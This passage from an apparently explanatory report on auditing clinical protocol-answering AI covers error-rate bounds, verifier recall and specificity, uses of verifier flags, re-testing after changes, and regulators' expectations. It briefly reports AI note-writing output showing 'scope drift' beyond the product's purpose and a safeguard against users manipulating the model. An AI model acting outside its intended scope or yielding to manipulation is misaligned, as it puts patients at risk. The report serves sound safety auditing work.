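where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the claims are right or wrong together). Dividing the number of claims by D gives the effective sample size. The table shows the approximate bound when 300 claims come from 30 answers of ten claims each, and none contains a severe error:

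| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

If a sample contains no severe errors, the auditor has to estimate their correlation, ρ, from less serious errors or an earlier audit, and should show the bound for more than one value of ρ.

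At a correlation of 0.2, reviewers need 840 claims from 84 answers to get back to a bound of 1%. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent about 2.4 minutes on each label, so two reviewers who each label every claim would need about 68 hours in total. Reviewers could instead check one random claim from each of 300 answers. This removes the clustering within answers, but they would have to read 300 questions and sets of passages. Errors can also cluster by protocol, since one badly extracted table may affect every answer that uses it, so the questions should cover many protocols.

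Measuring the verifier's accuracy requires reviewing additional claims. If its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is near 50%, a review of 100 independent flags can estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. If the error rate among accepted claims is 3%, a review of 1,000 of them can estimate that rate to within about one percentage point.

### Why a score of 0.95 has no clinical meaning by itself

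A faithfulness score of 0.95 means that 50 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, whatever those claims are about. If all 50 concern food, the system may be safe enough to use, but if ten of them are wrong doses, it probably isn't.

The score also depends on the verifier. With the verifier from the earlier example (80% recall and 95% specificity), a flawless system scores only 0.95 because of false alarms, and a system whose true faithfulness is 0.95 scores 0.91. With a verifier that has 39% recall and 98% specificity, close to the projection for the cardiology audit, a system whose true faithfulness is about 0.92 would score 0.95. A hospital that required a score of 0.95 could therefore reject the more faithful system and accept the less faithful one if the two were scored with different verifiers.

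Weak recall also raises the upper bound on the error rate when a verifier finds no errors. If a verifier that catches 39% of severe errors flags nothing in 300 independent claims, the upper bound on the severe error rate is about 2.5%, compared with 1% for a verifier that catches them all.

A more useful requirement would limit the rate of severe errors confirmed by clinicians, for example to fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims with 95% confidence. The limit should depend on how much people will use the system. At 200 questions a day and eight claims per answer, a severe error rate of 1% means 16 severe errors a day. A system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of showing no severe errors in a review of 300 independent claims.

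MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) also argues that thresholds should be clinically meaningful, not just statistically detectable. It reports a proposal to combine error frequency with severity instead of relying on one precision score. In a discussion of automated transcription, some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee better than 99% accuracy themselves. A hospital can measure its own clinicians' accuracy for comparison by asking them to answer some of the audit questions by hand, using the protocol, and reviewing their answers in the same way as the model's.

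### Using the verifier in daily work

Suppose that 3% of the 1,600 daily claims are unsupported. The verifier with 80% recall and 95% specificity would flag about 116 claims a day, of which 38 would be real errors, and miss about ten. What these mistakes cost depends on how the hospital uses the flags:

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The clinician gets no answer and has to search the protocol. | The error arrives in an answer that seems to have passed a check. |
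| Warn the reader | Clinicians learn to ignore the warnings. | The clinician may take the missing warning as approval. |
| Send the claim to a reviewer | The reviewer loses a few minutes and the answer comes late. | The error reaches the clinician without review. |
| Monitor trends | Small, if the false alarm rate stays constant. | Small for the trend, but the patient has no protection. |

**Blocking** needs very high specificity. If false alarms occur independently, this verifier would block 34% of answers whose eight claims are all supported. Keeping that share below 5% would require a specificity of about 99.4%. Blocking only on severe claims, such as doses and contraindications, makes the target easier to reach.

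Showing a warning with an answer is less disruptive than withholding the answer, because the clinician can still read it. A warning works best if it shows the relevant protocol line, so that the clinician can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

Human review of all 116 flags would take about four and a half hours a day at the pace in the VeriFact study. Human review therefore suits written advice that can wait, but not questions from the bedside.

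**Trend monitoring** requires the least accuracy from the verifier. If the share of unsupported claims doubled from 3% to 6%, the flagged share would rise from 7.25% to 9.5%, which would be obvious within a week at this volume. The verifier cannot identify the cause of a rise, which could be a faulty index or harder questions.

TORTUS, whose software writes notes from recorded consultations, has tested a live filter of this kind that removes hallucinated content from the notes. The company describes its results in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). In virtual tests, the filter cut the share of text chunks showing "scope drift" (behaviour outside the product's intended purpose) from 2.2% to 0.3%. With real consultations, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%. A second safeguard, against users' attempts to manipulate the model, worked in virtual tests but made little difference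 in real use, where such attempts were rare. Before launch, a hospital should therefore run its system on real questions for a period and audit the answers, without showing them to anyone but the auditors.

The MHRA programme report warns that users may check outputs less carefully as they come to trust a product, and suggests review time and the extent of users' edits as possible signs. A more direct test is to add a few outputs about invented patients, with known errors, to the reviewers' queue and count how many of the errors they catch.

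### Re-testing after a change

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, has a plan for managing changes that other teams could follow. According to the MHRA programme report, the plan covers changes to the prompt, reference data, language model and monitoring settings, with separate triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off for each. The team also uses the measures it monitors in normal use, including hallucination rate, groundedness and completeness, to decide whether a change can go ahead. The project found that using a language model as a judge did not provide enough assurance by itself.

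For a protocol system, the right test depends on what has changed:

- **The answering model.** Put the same questions to the old and new models, and have clinicians compare the claims that differ. Include omissions and refusals.
- **The guideline.** Update the reference answers, remove the old version from the index, and test every question that the revision affects. Add a sample of unaffected questions, because new chunks can change what the search returns for them.
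- **The verifier.** Run the old and new verifiers on stored claims that clinicians have already judged, and measure recall and specificity again. Faithfulness scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so the trend has to restart.

A change to the decomposer also requires a new baseline. Suppliers may change a hosted model without clearly announcing it, so the hospital should also run a small fixed set of questions every week. Developers should not tune the system on that set or on the main audit questions, because it may then do well on those questions without doing well on others.

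### What regulators expect

No US, UK or EU rule sets a minimum faithfulness score. Regulators focus more on whether clinicians can understand and question a recommendation, and on how the product performs in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most specific. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One of the four criteria is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, FDA recommends that the software:

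- identify its sources, such as clinical guidelines "with the date or version";
- explain how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria;
- point out missing or unexpected data;
- put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the clinician.

A belcotran answer could do much of this by showing line 3 and the protocol's version, and stating that a clearance of 20 mL/min falls between 15 and 29. Software for urgent, critical decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. FDA treats software that fails the criterion as a device rather than banning it. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers also meets the definition of a device.

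The guidance doesn't say how often a cited source must support its claim, so a hospital needs the citation checks as well.

In the UK, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device. Participants in the MHRA hallucination workshop favoured references to high-quality sources and suggested that acceptable hallucination rates could be set before approval and monitored afterwards. The workshop report is not formal policy. In September 2026, an independent commission recommended staged authorisation for new models and continuous monitoring in real use, according to the government press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). These recommendations are advisory, and the government promised to respond formally later.

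In the EU, AI-based medical devices fall under both the AI Act and the existing device regulations. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include transparency, human oversight, logging and accuracy, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that a May 2026 agreement postponed these duties for medical technologies by two years, to 2 August 2028. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), updated in October, describes the change as enacted.
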